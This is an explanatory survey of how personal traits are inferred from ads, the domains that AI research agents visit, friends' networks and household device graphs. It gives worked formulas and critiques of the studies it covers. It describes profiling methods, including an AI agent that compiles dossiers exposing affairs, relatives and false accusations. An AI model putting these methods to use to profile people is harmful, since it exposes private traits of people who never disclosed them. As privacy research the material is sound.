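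The two newer models shown were much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash at inferring gender from the same descriptions, but they showed no similar improvement for party. The results for whole ad histories come only from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they probably understate what current models could infer about gender.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that "actionable profiling is feasible even within short observation windows", but their evidence for this is weaker. Given one session at a time, Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right in 59% of all 63,864 sessions and party in 35%. If sessions had the same mix as the volunteers, always giving the same answer would have scored 64% for gender and 37% for party. Combining many sessions made a large difference for gender and age. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on gender from a single session, but only on the sample of 100.

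The cost comparison is more convincing. The model took a little over two minutes to describe the ads in 100 sessions and guess the traits, at a cost of about 18 US cents. A person needed about two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. At the model's price, even mediocre guesses can be worth making for someone who wants profiles of a million people.

### What shuffling the ads tested

As a control, the researchers gave the model the same material in random order. Shuffling made almost no difference within single sessions. For whole histories, accuracy fell from 75% to 70% for gender and from 41% to 38% for age, stayed at 40% for party, and rose by one percentage point for income.

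This suggests that the order of the ads matters little and that most of the information comes from which ads a person sees. The drop for gender and age might mean that changes over time help with prediction, but the paper gives no margin of error for the shuffled results. The paper is also unclear about what the researchers shuffled, since one passage describes mixing the order of sessions and another the order of ads within them.

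Although the paper calls this test "Random Control", it does not measure chance, because each person keeps all of their own ads. It therefore cannot distinguish between what the model learned from the ads and what it would have assumed without them. Giving the model another person's ads, or none, would have tested that.

In *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), a UNSW news item about the study, Chen advises people to limit their browser extensions' permissions and use the available ad settings. He adds that users cannot fully solve the problem themselves because they cannot easily opt out of online advertising.

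### Sites contacted by an AI research agent

Encryption hides the contents of a web page from an internet provider, but usually not the name of the site. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied what these names reveal when an AI research agent does the browsing. These agents use a language model to answer a question by searching the web and reading many sites. Some people run them on their own computers for privacy, but their traffic still passes through the internet provider. The agents in the study typically contacted 70 to 140 domains for each question, which exposes many more site names than a person would by looking up one or two pages.

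The researchers used artificial personas from an existing dataset instead of real users. Each persona had 32 traits, such as age, religion and occupation. For each one, the researchers picked five traits at random and had GPT-4o write 21 to 35 questions, spread over seven sessions, that would reveal all five. An agent researched the questions while the researchers recorded the domains it contacted. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three worked examples and asked it to infer the traits of 35 other personas from the domain names.

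In one worked example, such a list includes the sites of the US immigration service, the San Diego Democrats, a language exchange and several companies that serve taxi and limousine drivers. The persona is a driver from Bulgaria who became a US citizen and supports the Democrats.

The researchers scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the true answer:

| Trait | Average score |
| --- | --- |
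| Health insurance | 0.98 |
| Veteran status | 0.90 |
| Employment status | 0.88 |
| Language spoken at home | 0.86 |
| Marital status, sex, race, religion, household type | 0.73–0.77 |
| Political views, citizenship, education, children, place of birth, income | 0.66–0.70 |

Lifestyle and personality scored lower. Seven sessions gave better results than three. The traits the questions were designed to reveal generally scored higher than the others, though many of the others still scored above 0.5.

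These scores are hard to interpret because the paper gives no majority baseline. Most Americans have health insurance and few are veterans, so if the personas resemble the population, always answering "insured" and "not a veteran" would also score well on the top two traits. All three worked examples were non-veterans, which would have encouraged the model to give that answer. The income scoring was also generous. It divided the error by $200,000, so a guess off by $60,000 still scored 0.70.

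The paper's averages are also inconsistent. Thirteen of its 16 demographic traits are in the table with scores of at least 0.66, so the average for all 16 should be above 0.6, but the paper reports 0.45. Perhaps one calculation counted unanswered traits as zero and the other left them out.

The experiment shows that a trait revealed in a user's question can affect which sites an agent visits, and can then be inferred from the names of those sites. We can't tell from it how often this would happen with real people, who don't write their questions to reveal five chosen traits. Kalimeri and colleagues' study of real Americans is better evidence of what domain names can reveal, though it covers people's own browsing rather than an agent's. Their models predicted gender well, but party and income much less well.

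Jeong and colleagues also tested a defence in which the agent researched decoy questions from an invented person with conflicting traits. This lowered the median score by 24% for work-related traits but by only 8% for demographic traits.

### Traffic patterns, reactions and browser settings

An observer might see even less than the names of sites. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) used only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets, the small units in which data travel over a network. From 1,000 packets at a time, their classifier distinguished 15 personas and a mixed group of others with about 84% accuracy, where guessing would achieve about 6%. The personas mostly represented browsing styles, such as comparing prices or skimming recommended items, and language-model agents acted them out on ten websites. Real people with the same style probably vary more than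 an agent that follows the same written profile each time, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would identify a real person's traits.

Advertisers can also infer the traits of people who react to an ad, because they know which group they asked the platform to reach. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (Li, 2026) simulated this with artificial users and reached an AUC of only about 0.64 after 160 campaigns.

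Browser settings are an older example of a weak signal. Websites can read details such as screen size and preferred language, which companies combine to recognise a device without cookies. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* used 13 such details from 8,400 Americans to predict their traits. Besides modest results for gender, it reports AUCs of 0.70 for being Asian, 0.68 for being Black, 0.64 for being 55 or older, and 0.60 for being Hispanic. For household income, the AUC was about 0.61 for incomes below $50,000 and 0.62 for incomes of $100,000 or more, but 0.52 for incomes in between, which is barely better than guessing.

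A few browser and device settings are strong signals of ethnicity or income. Hispanic people made up 11% of the sample but more than 45% of those whose browser listed US Spanish as a language, a likelihood ratio of at least 6.6. People with household incomes under $50,000 made up 35% of the sample but more than 60% of those whose device reported two gigabytes of memory, a ratio of at least 2.8. Most people have no such settings, which helps explain why the overall predictions were weak.

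Making a person harder to identify does not always hide their traits. For example, browsers round the amount of memory they report to a power of two so that fewer devices stand out. This puts each person in a larger group, but the group with little memory still contains a disproportionate number of people with low incomes.

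## Inferring traits from friends and contacts

The predictions described so far use what a person did or saw, but a system can sometimes infer traits just from data on who the person's friends are. This works because of homophily, the tendency of friends to be alike. People choose friends who resemble them, grow more alike over time, and meet at schools, workplaces and places of worship that have already brought similar people together. A system can use the resemblance without information about which of these caused it.

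Homophily is a matter of degree. If 20% of people worked nights and everyone picked friends at random, about 20% of a night worker's friends would also work nights. Homophily for this trait is strong if the actual figure is 60% and weak if it is 24%.

### Averaging over contacts

The simplest predictor takes the weighted average of the contacts' probabilities:

pᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that person i has the trait, pⱼ is the probability for contact j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection, such as how many messages they exchange. For people who have disclosed the trait, p stays fixed at 1 or 0. For everyone else, the system starts with a guess, such as the base rate. It then calculates the averages and repeats the calculation with the new values until they stop changing.

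Suppose that four people in a network of five have said whether they work nights, and Mia has not:

| Person | Works nights | Contacts (strength of connection) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | Undisclosed | Omar (3), Lena (1), Paul (1) |
| Omar | Yes | Mia (3), Lena (1) |
| Lena | Yes | Mia (1), Omar (1) |
| Paul | No | Mia (1), Ruth (1) |
| Ruth | No | Paul (1) |

Mia's estimate is (3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0)/5, or 80%. It stops changing after one round because all her contacts have fixed values.

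Repetition matters when two connected people are both silent. If Paul withdraws his answer, his estimate depends on Mia's and hers depends on his:

| Round | Mia | Paul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start (base rate) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 84% | 10% |
| 2 | 82% | 42% |
| 3 | 88% | 41% |
| Settled | 89% | 44% |

Paul does not work nights, but he has not disclosed this. The system estimates a 44% chance that he does, even though Ruth, his only contact who has disclosed anything, does not work nights either. His estimate is this high because of Mia, another contact, whose own value is also an estimate. Hers is 89%, but it would be 80% if Paul had disclosed that he does not work nights.

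### When homophily is weak

The formula contains no measure of homophily, so it gives Mia 80% even if night workers choose their friends at random. Bayes' rule can correct this by treating each contact as a signal. Let a be the share of night workers' contacts who work nights, and b the share of other people's contacts who do. A contact who works nights then has a likelihood ratio of a/b, and a contact who does not has a ratio of (1 − a)/(1 − b). Going back to the network in which only Mia is silent, she has two contacts of the first kind and one of the second. If each counts once and they are conditionally independent, her odds are

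0.25 × (a/b)² × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

| Homophily | a | b | Probability that Mia works nights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Moderate | 40% | 15% | 56% |
| Weak | 24% | 19% | 27% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The answer happens to match the weighted average when homophily is strong, but when homophily is weak, the same three contacts raise the estimate only seven points above the base rate. A system can estimate a and b from people who have disclosed the trait. A system that only averages will produce badly overconfident estimates for any trait that friends seldom share.

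### Friends of friends

A trait can be predictable from a network even if friends do not resemble each other. In *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends*, Altenburger and Ugander (2018) showed that this can result from "monophily", the presence of people with an unusually strong preference for friends of one kind, whether or not they are of that kind themselves.

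In a hypothetical network that is half women, half of the women and half of the men have friend groups that are 80% female, and the rest have groups that are 20% female. Women and men both average 50% female friends, so there is no homophily, and averaging over a person's friends can't be used to infer that person's gender.

But a woman is more likely than a man to appear in a mostly female circle. Of her friends, 80% are people with mostly female circles and 20% are people with mostly male ones. The share of women among her friends' other friends is therefore

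0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

For a man, the chance that a friend's other friend is a woman is 32%. A predictor can use this by looking at the gender of the friends' other friends instead of the friends themselves. Each friend with a mostly female circle multiplies the odds that the person is a woman by 4 (0.8/0.2), and each friend with a mostly male circle divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, someone with two friends whose circles are mostly female and one whose circle is mostly male has an 80% probability of being a woman.

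Altenburger and Ugander focused on gender because gender homophily is often weak or absent in real networks. Their result means that a network can reveal a trait even when friends differ on it. Such a trait is also harder to protect, because the revealing data belong to people the person may never have met.

### Shadow profiles of sexual orientation

A shadow profile is information that a company derives about a person, who may not be a user, from data supplied by others. The term became widely known in 2013, when a bug revealed that Facebook had gathered members' email addresses and phone numbers from contact lists other members had uploaded. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014), Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer tested what a social network could infer from such data. They claimed only that a company could try to build such profiles of sexual orientation, not that any had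 done so.

Researchers used public profiles from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. The Internet Archive had copied the profiles before Friendster dropped its social features. The data covered 3.4 million early users, mostly American, and 11 million friendships between them. Users could say whether they were interested in dating or having a relationship with men, women or both. The researchers combined this answer with each user's gender to sort people into groups.

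Homophily in this network was modest. About 30% of friendships joined two people in the same group, compared with the roughly 21% that the group sizes imply if everyone had the same number of friends and picked them at random. The paper nevertheless takes the 30% figure as a sign that people often form friendships within their own group.

The first experiment concerned members who don't disclose their orientation. The researchers took about a million users who had stated an interest and hid the answers of a random share. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the rest. Its inputs were counts of the genders, relationship statuses and orientations among each person's friends, friends of friends, and people one step further out.

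The second experiment concerned people without accounts. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could treat early users as members and later ones as people who had not yet joined. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had shared their contact lists, and predicted each non-member's group using only the members who knew them.

To score the predictions, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

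κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 is perfect. For each group, they fitted a straight line to measure how quickly κ rose as other people shared more or joined. In the table, a figure of 0.24 means κ would rise by 0.24 if the proportion of people sharing or joining went from 0% to 100%. The last column assumes 90% of members shared their contacts.

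| Group | Share of the sample | Rise in κ for silent members as others disclose | Rise in κ for non-members as others join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heterosexual men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Heterosexual women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gay women | 2% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Among silent members, gay men lost the most privacy when others disclosed. The model found only 2% to 4% of gay women, though its precision for them reached 60%, which is high for a group that makes up 2% of the sample.

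The results for non-members are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. In a test where 60% of people had joined and 90% of members had shared their contacts, the model correctly classified 52% of non-members who had at least one member friend. If these non-members had the same mix of groups as the whole sample, guessing "heterosexual man" every time would have been right for 47%. The task was hard because the model had to infer gender as well as sexual orientation, and it did better for people with more member friends or better-connected ones. But for a typical non-member, the contact lists added little to a guess from base rates.

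The non-members in this experiment eventually joined Friendster, and the model used the friendships they recorded there, which may differ from the contacts in an address book. People who never join any network may have fewer friends who do, or different kinds of friends.

### Guessing who knows whom

A platform can infer traits from a person's contacts only if it knows who those contacts are. Members' contact lists show only which non-members each member knows. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) asked whether a platform could also work out which non-members know each other.

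The researchers took the Facebook friendships of students at five US universities and treated each network as a complete community. They then treated some students as non-members and hid the friendships among them. Nobody knows exactly how people decide to join a platform, so the researchers simulated it in five ways, from each member bringing in all their friends to everyone deciding independently.

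For each pair of non-members with at least one member friend in common, the model received only facts about the structure of the network, such as how many member friends the two shared and how many of those friends knew each other. It received no names, ages or other personal details. The researchers trained it on data from four universities and tested it on the fifth, so it could not succeed by memorising one campus.

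The AUC was at least 0.85, even with cautious assumptions about how many people had joined and how many members had shared their contacts. Predictions generally improved as either number rose. Most predicted friendships could still be wrong, because pairs of strangers far outnumbered pairs of friends. Students on one campus also form unusually dense networks, so shared friends are probably more informative there than in a city.

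The study's method could identify the connections needed to predict traits, although the study did not predict traits itself. If a platform infers that two non-members know each other, it can use information about one to estimate a trait of the other. A platform can also infer connections from shared devices, even between people who have never listed each other as contacts.

### Combining friends with behaviour

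A person's friends and behaviour reveal different things, so a system that uses both might do better than one that uses either alone. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, tested this on 1.1 million users of Google+, Google's former social network. They combined users' friendships with the apps, books, films and other items those users had publicly reviewed on Google Play, and tried to infer what subject each user had studied, who employed them, and which cities they had lived in.

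Simply joining the two sets of data into one long list of features made predictions worse, partly because friendships and reviews differ in scale and in how many gaps they have. The researchers instead built a single network that contained people, reviewed items and stated traits, and used it to hold a kind of vote:

1. The person whose traits they want to infer, the target, starts with all the votes.
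2. In each round, everyone who holds votes passes them to their friends, to people who reviewed the same items, and to people who stated the same traits. A fixed fraction of all votes goes back to the target.
3. Once the numbers settle, each person divides their votes among the traits they have stated, and the trait with the most votes wins.

A person with 60 votes who named one city gives it all 60, while a person with 80 votes who named four cities gives each of them 20. The second step can be written as

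s ← αe + (1 − α)Mᵀs

where s lists everyone's votes, M gives the share that each person passes to each other person, e puts all the votes on the target, and α is the fraction that returns. The return is essential. Gong and Liu proved that if α is 0 and the network is connected, the votes settle into the same pattern whoever the target is, so the method predicts the same traits for everyone. With a larger α, more votes stay close to the target.

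The method correctly inferred a city for 57% of users. It also measured confidence in each prediction by checking whether a few cities had received far more votes than the others. For the half of users with the highest-confidence predictions, it was right more than 90% of the time. It was therefore right for at most about a quarter of the other half, so an attacker who can choose targets does much better than one who needs to locate a particular person.

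Precision was more than 20% higher than with earlier methods that used only friends, and about twice as high as with those that used only behaviour. Friends were probably more useful than reviews here because people make friends where they study, work and live, so the three traits lead to friendships. The result is weaker evidence about traits such as a health condition. Researchers can check a prediction only for people who have stated the answer, and only 8% of users had named one of the 70 cities in the study.

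### What contacts' posts can predict

Contacts may reveal more than a few traits. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) asked how well one could predict what a Twitter user would write next from their contacts' earlier posts. They estimated how much information the posts contained and calculated the highest accuracy any method could reach with it, rather than building a predictor. Kulshrestha and colleagues took a similar approach to web browsing.

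Predictions from contacts' posts alone could reach 95% of the accuracy possible when the user's own posts were included. Posts from eight or nine contacts were about as informative as the user's own. The paper concluded that one could, in principle, profile a person who had left the platform altogether.

The 95% is a share of the best possible accuracy in predicting a person's words, so the actual accuracy is below 95%. Some of the predictability must come from ordinary English, since almost anyone's posts help to predict that "of" will often precede "the". The study supports the claim that friends write about similar things, but it does not show that traits such as religion or income could be inferred for someone who posts nothing, using only their friends' posts.

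### Whom these methods misread

People whose friends differ from them are the hardest to predict. On Friendster, gay men commonly had circles in which about 10% of their member friends were also gay men. That is more than twice the group's 4% share of the sample, so there was homophily, but most of their friends still belonged to other groups. When gay men with such circles were treated as non-members, the model identified only 9% of them. It identified more of those whose share of gay friends was between 20% and 50%.

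A system that assigns people the most common trait among their friends will nearly always misclassify members of small groups. Someone from a group that makes up 4% of the population can strongly prefer friends from that group and still have mostly friends from outside it. Comparing a trait's share among a person's friends with its share in the population works better, but it wrongly labels a heterosexual man as gay if he has several gay friends.

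The largest gap in the evidence is about the people who matter most, those who choose not to disclose. Sarigol and colleagues tested their predictions only on people who had stated their answers, by hiding the answers of some at random. More than half of the public profiles stated no romantic interest in anyone, and the researchers left these out because they could not check the predictions. People who keep quiet may differ from people who answer, for example because their families would disapprove, and their friends may keep quiet for the same reason.

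Selective disclosure also distorts the inputs. Suppose a man has ten friends, two of whom are gay. If all ten disclose their orientation, the share who are gay is 20%. If one of the gay friends withholds it and the other nine disclose, the share falls to one in nine, or 11%. A system trained on people who disclose freely can therefore underestimate a trait where people have the most reason to hide it.

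### AI agents that trace relatives and partners

Homophily gives only a probability that a person has a trait, but documents about them may record it directly. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates a person using sources anyone can query online, then writes a dossier. It starts with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. Its sources include social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which let users search data from past leaks.

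The agent made several of its discoveries by working out how people were connected. It identified one volunteer as the child of a particular colonel, although neither had written publicly that they were related. For another, it pieced together the timelines of two relationships and found that they overlapped, which exposed an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden. It also found that a volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

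The researchers compared the agent with three professional investigators on 88 questions about the families, relationships, homes and lives of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report on a Russian security news site, gives the results:

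| | Average cost of an investigation | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators, in about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| AI agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| AI agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. The comparison somewhat favoured the agent, because the investigators could not interview anyone or visit places, as they normally would. The percentages are also rough, because there were only seven volunteers. But an 18-fold difference in cost is so large that even sizeable errors would not eliminate it.

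In a larger test, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and cost about $100 each. Readers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate of the time a person would need to produce something similar was 30 hours. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover.

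Almost 97% also found at least one error. A closer check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be shown to be true or false. The two results are compatible because long dossiers contain many statements. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, a dossier with 100 statements has a 95% chance of containing at least one false statement.

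Some of the errors were false connections, as when the agent mistook a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat for the profile of a volunteer's sister. The agent also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which that person said could end a career. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm. Readers have little reason to doubt a false statement in a dossier when they have just confirmed many of the other facts in it.

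This is a different kind of evidence from that in the Friendster study. An agent can find a person's hidden half-brother even if the two have nothing in common, but only if someone has left a trace of the relationship. Averaging over contacts needs no such trace, but it gives only a probable answer. A system could combine the two methods by estimating a person's other traits from the relatives and partners an agent finds.

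### One person's refusal to share

Even if a person withholds their data, others can supply it. Someone who hides their friend list still appears on the lists of friends who don't, and Gong and Liu note that an outsider can record a friendship if either person's list is public. A person without an account has no settings to change. After the 2013 bug, Facebook officials argued that collecting contact details from members was not a breach of privacy because the members had submitted them voluntarily, although the people those details belonged to had not.

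The risk to someone who keeps a trait private can also grow as other users disclose theirs. On Friendster, the trend for gay men who did not disclose their orientation implies that κ rises by about 0.19 when the share of other users who disclose theirs goes from 10% to 90%. Most of those users probably never consider what their own profile reveals about a friend. Some discrimination laws forbid mistreating people because of someone they are associated with, but these laws do not prevent the inference.

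False information may not help much either. 爱范儿 describes a test in which researchers planted harmless lies about one volunteer. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed a birth year and home town on social platforms, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared its sources and reported that the volunteer seemed to be deliberately hiding some details. Only the lie about the girlfriend had any effect, and it just made the agent spend 5% more on checking. Bigger or more consistent lies might work better, but relatives and friends would have to tell them too.

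Refusing to share still has some value, because it withholds the most direct evidence. In the five-person network, if Mia doesn't answer, the system has only an estimate of 80%, which could be wrong, whereas an honest answer would make it certain. But she has no control over that estimate. If Omar moves to the day shift and updates his profile, it falls to 20%, although nothing about Mia has changed.

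## Inferring traits from shared homes and devices

People who live together usually share an internet connection and a television, and sometimes a laptop or a streaming account. Advertising companies use this to build household graphs, databases that link the devices, accounts and addresses that seem to belong to one home. One person's activity can then change what a system infers about someone else in the household.

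### Certain and probable links

Logins provide the most reliable links between devices. If someone signs in to the same account on a phone and a laptop, the company that runs the account can link the two. *Cross-Device Tracking* (2017), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explains how the link can spread to companies the person has never dealt with. A website converts the person's email address into random-looking characters and sends them to an advertising network. The same address always produces the same characters, so the network can recognise the person on other sites that do this. When FTC staff tested 100 popular websites, 16 shared usernames or email addresses with other companies, either as typed or in scrambled form.

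A login proves that two devices used the same account, but not that the same person used both. Without a login, companies look for evidence that makes a link probable:

- Devices on the same Wi-Fi network usually have the same public IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection to websites.
- A phone that shares an IP address with one computer in office hours and with another in the evening probably belongs to someone who uses both.
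- Two phones that visit the same unusual combination of websites may have the same owner.

### From shared IP addresses to homes

Malloy, Cahn and Koller (2020), in *Digital Contact Tracing Using IP Colocation*, describe how Comscore, an audience-measurement company, turns shared IP addresses into households. In each time period, the method gives every pair of devices on the same IP address a score of 1/N, where N is the number of devices there. It then adds up each pair's scores over six weeks:

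wᵢⱼ = Σ 1/N

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between devices i and j. In a home with four devices, each period together adds 0.25 to the link between any two of them. In a café with 50 devices, it adds 0.02. The method keeps only links stronger than a cutoff. The researchers used a cutoff of 0.8, so two devices need four periods together in the home, or 41 in the café, to stay linked. The method also ignores IP addresses with very many devices.

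Another algorithm divides the remaining network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. A high cutoff tends to produce groups of identifiers that belong to one person, a lower one produces households, and a still lower one merges households with relatives, friends and colleagues. *Internet Device Graphs* (Malloy, 2017) reported 1.2 billion devices in the US, which the method divided into 100 million households. The average of 12 per household is probably so high because the method counts browser cookies and advertising IDs as devices, and one machine can have several.

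Malloy and colleagues checked the groups against more than 5,000 homes where volunteers had installed a router that recorded which devices connected to it. The groups matched the real homes best in mid-April 2020, when many Americans were staying at home because of the pandemic. At other times, people's phones also connect to Wi-Fi at work and in other people's homes, which makes households harder to separate. According to TVREV's *The Data Science Behind IP Address Matching*, people who often use a partner's or parent's Wi-Fi show up in several places, but the finished graph assigns each device to a single home. A teenager who splits the week between separated parents is therefore placed in only one of their households.

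### GraphTrack

Comscore's method groups devices by home. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GraphTrack*, tried to work out which devices belong to the same person, which could help a company tell the members of a household apart. Their algorithm needs only a list of the IP addresses each device used and the website domains it visited:

1. It builds two graphs. One links each device to the IP addresses it used, and the other links each device to the domains it visited. The weight of a link is the number of times this happened, divided by the device's total so that heavy users do not seem similar to everyone.
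2. It measures how close each device is to every other device by simulating a random walk that starts at the first device. At each step, the walk returns to the start with a probability of 15%. Otherwise it follows a link, choosing links with larger weights more often.
3. It assumes that nobody has more than K devices, and lists the K − 1 devices most similar to each one. It links two devices only if each is on the other's list.
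4. It assigns devices to the same person if every pair in the group has a link.

The similarity score is the share of time the walk spends at the other device. The algorithm calculates it with the same kind of formula Gong and Liu used to pass votes between friends.

The walk can connect devices that have no website in common. In the researchers' example, someone uses Twitter on a phone and Facebook on a desktop computer. A method that counts shared sites gives this pair a score of 0. But another person uses both sites on a phone, so the walk can go from the first phone to Twitter, to the second phone, to Facebook and then to the desktop. The correct desktop gets a score of 0.032, compared with 0.026 for an unrelated one. In a real dataset of 107 people, eight had a pattern like this, and GraphTrack matched the devices of all eight.

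With K = 2, each device's list has only one entry. If a phone's closest match is a laptop, but the laptop's closest match is a tablet, the algorithm does not link the phone to the laptop. The most accurate version ran this test on each graph separately and linked two devices if they passed on either graph. A company that knows some true pairs from logins can also use them to set a minimum score.

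| Data | Known pairs used for training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones and desktops of 44 people, with IP addresses and domains | 63 | 0.89 |
| Devices of 154,508 users of one website, with IP addresses only | None | 0.43 |
| Same website | Those of half the users | 0.60 |

The 0.89 means GraphTrack matched 39 of the 44 people's devices correctly, matched two wrongly and found no match for three. The best earlier method matched 37 correctly, two fewer. The website test was larger but had less information about each device. Accuracy there fell from 0.61 for people with two devices to 0.41 for people with five. Both tests included only people with at least two devices, so neither measured how often GraphTrack would wrongly match someone's only device to another person's.

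On the website data, the method from Malloy's 2017 paper scored only 0.21. This score is not a fair measure of how well the method finds households, because the task was to find one person's devices. Grouping a couple's phones together is correct in a household graph but counts as an error in that task.

Wang and colleagues got better results on this dataset when they used only the first part of each IP address, which is shared by a block of 256 neighbouring addresses. One likely reason is that internet providers often change a home's IP address, sometimes to another in the same block.

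### What passes between members of a household

Suppose that Sara, who is pregnant, lives with her partner Tom, their six-year-old daughter and a lodger called Ben. A company has linked all their devices to one home and applies whatever it infers from any of them to every adult:

| Activity or fact | Inference | Correct for | Wrong for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sara searches for pregnancy vitamins | Expecting a baby | Sara and Tom | Ben |
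| The daughter watches cartoons on the television | Parent of a young child | Sara and Tom | Ben |
| Ben looks for a new job | Looking for work | Ben | Sara and Tom |
| Most households in the area have high incomes | High income | Perhaps Sara and Tom | Perhaps Ben |

Household data are most useful for inferring traits that people in the same home tend to share. They are less useful for traits such as age, which usually differ within a family.

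The inference in the last row of the table is based on where people live, not on their behaviour. Once a graph includes a postal address, a company can attach the area's typical income or ethnicity to everyone who lives there. If 70% of an area's households have high incomes, labelling everyone as high-income will be wrong for the other 30%, and a lodger is more likely than a homeowner to be in that group. Fortuna and colleagues found that area data carry some information about income, but such data cannot distinguish between people at the same address.

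Companies make inferences about whole households. ConductAtlas' *Netflix Privacy Statement*, a third-party copy of the policy, mentions "inferences we make about you or your household", including the types of ads household members prefer. Netflix also receives demographic information from advertising companies.

Even if a company never assigns a trait to the wrong person, ads can reveal one household member's activity to another. In a harmless example from CBS News' *Targeted Ads*, a parent shops for skis as a present and ads for them appear on the child's phone. In a more serious example from the FTC report, a teenager who has not told her parents that she is gay browses on her phone, and her browsing affects the ads on the family computer.

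*Talon* (Solomos, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ads follow browsing from one device to another without a login. The researchers used a phone and a desktop on the same IP address, with a second desktop on a different IP address as a control. The phone visited websites matching an invented person's interests, and the researchers compared the ads that later appeared on the two desktops. Their average AUC for detecting ads that had followed the phone's browsing was 0.78, rising to 0.96 on websites chosen for their many known trackers. They meant the phone and desktop to represent one person's devices, but two people in the same home could produce much the same evidence.

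For *An Empirical Study of Mobile Ad Targeting*, Book and Wallach (2015) ran simulated phones on people's home connections. The phones had new device IDs and no history, but the researchers warned that Google's advertising system might still link the phones to the residents' own internet use.

### Wrong home or wrong person

A household graph can lead to a false inference in two ways. A linking error places a device or account in the wrong home, for example because a provider has given the family's old IP address to a neighbour. An attribution error assigns activity to the wrong person in the right home, as when Sara's searches make Tom appear to be a woman.

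The chance of reaching the right person combines both:

P(right person) = P(right home) × P(right person, if the home is right)

If a system matches a device to the right home 80% of the time, and then picks the right member of that home half the time, it identifies the right person 40% of the time. Matching every device to the right home would raise this only to 50%.

*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) identifies two design assumptions that lead to privacy problems. Designers often treat a household as a single unit, although its members may want to keep things from one another. They also assume that a "personal" device has only one user, although people often share their devices. Shared accounts cause the same problem for systems that estimate a user's age.

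More accurate linking can make it easier for people to learn one another's secrets. If the graph places Sara's phone in a stranger's home, the stranger may see ads for prams but is unlikely to know whose searches prompted them. If it places her phone correctly, the same ads may appear on a television she watches with relatives who do not know she is pregnant.

### The Truthset study

Advertisers often target particular homes through their televisions using commercial lists that link IP addresses to postal addresses or emails. Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) estimated how many of these links are correct. It covered about 938 million pairs of IP and postal addresses and 5.6 billion pairs of IP addresses and emails, all from six data providers, over three months ending in February 2025.

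Truthset compared the links with random samples of subscriber records from two internet providers and one television provider, which know the real household or email behind an IP address. It used these records to train models that estimated the probability that each link was correct. AdExchanger's *IP Address Match Rates Are a Joke* reports that the evidence included how recent a link was and how often it appeared across sources. Truthset did not check each of the 938 million pairs, so the headline figures are mostly estimates, which it marked as preliminary.

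| Link | Average accuracy | Least accurate provider | Most accurate provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IP address to postal address | 13% | 4% | 18% |
| IP address to email | 16% | 7% | 30% |

One reason for the low accuracy is that the data providers list too many IP addresses for each home, an average of 3.2 per postal address compared with 1.2 in the internet providers' records. Even if every true IP address were on the list, only 1.2 out of 3.2 links, or about 38%, could be correct. The data providers also seldom agreed, and 93% of links appeared in only one company's data.

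The 13% is an average over links, not ads. About 77% of the links to postal addresses had less than a 10% chance of being correct. For the average to be 13%, the remaining links must have averaged between 23% and 57%. An advertiser who could identify these more accurate links would reach the right home more than 13% of the time.

Truthset tested a step beyond grouping devices by household, which is attaching a postal address or email. A company can correctly work out that a phone and a television share a home without knowing where that home is, so the study does not show that household grouping fails 87% of the time.

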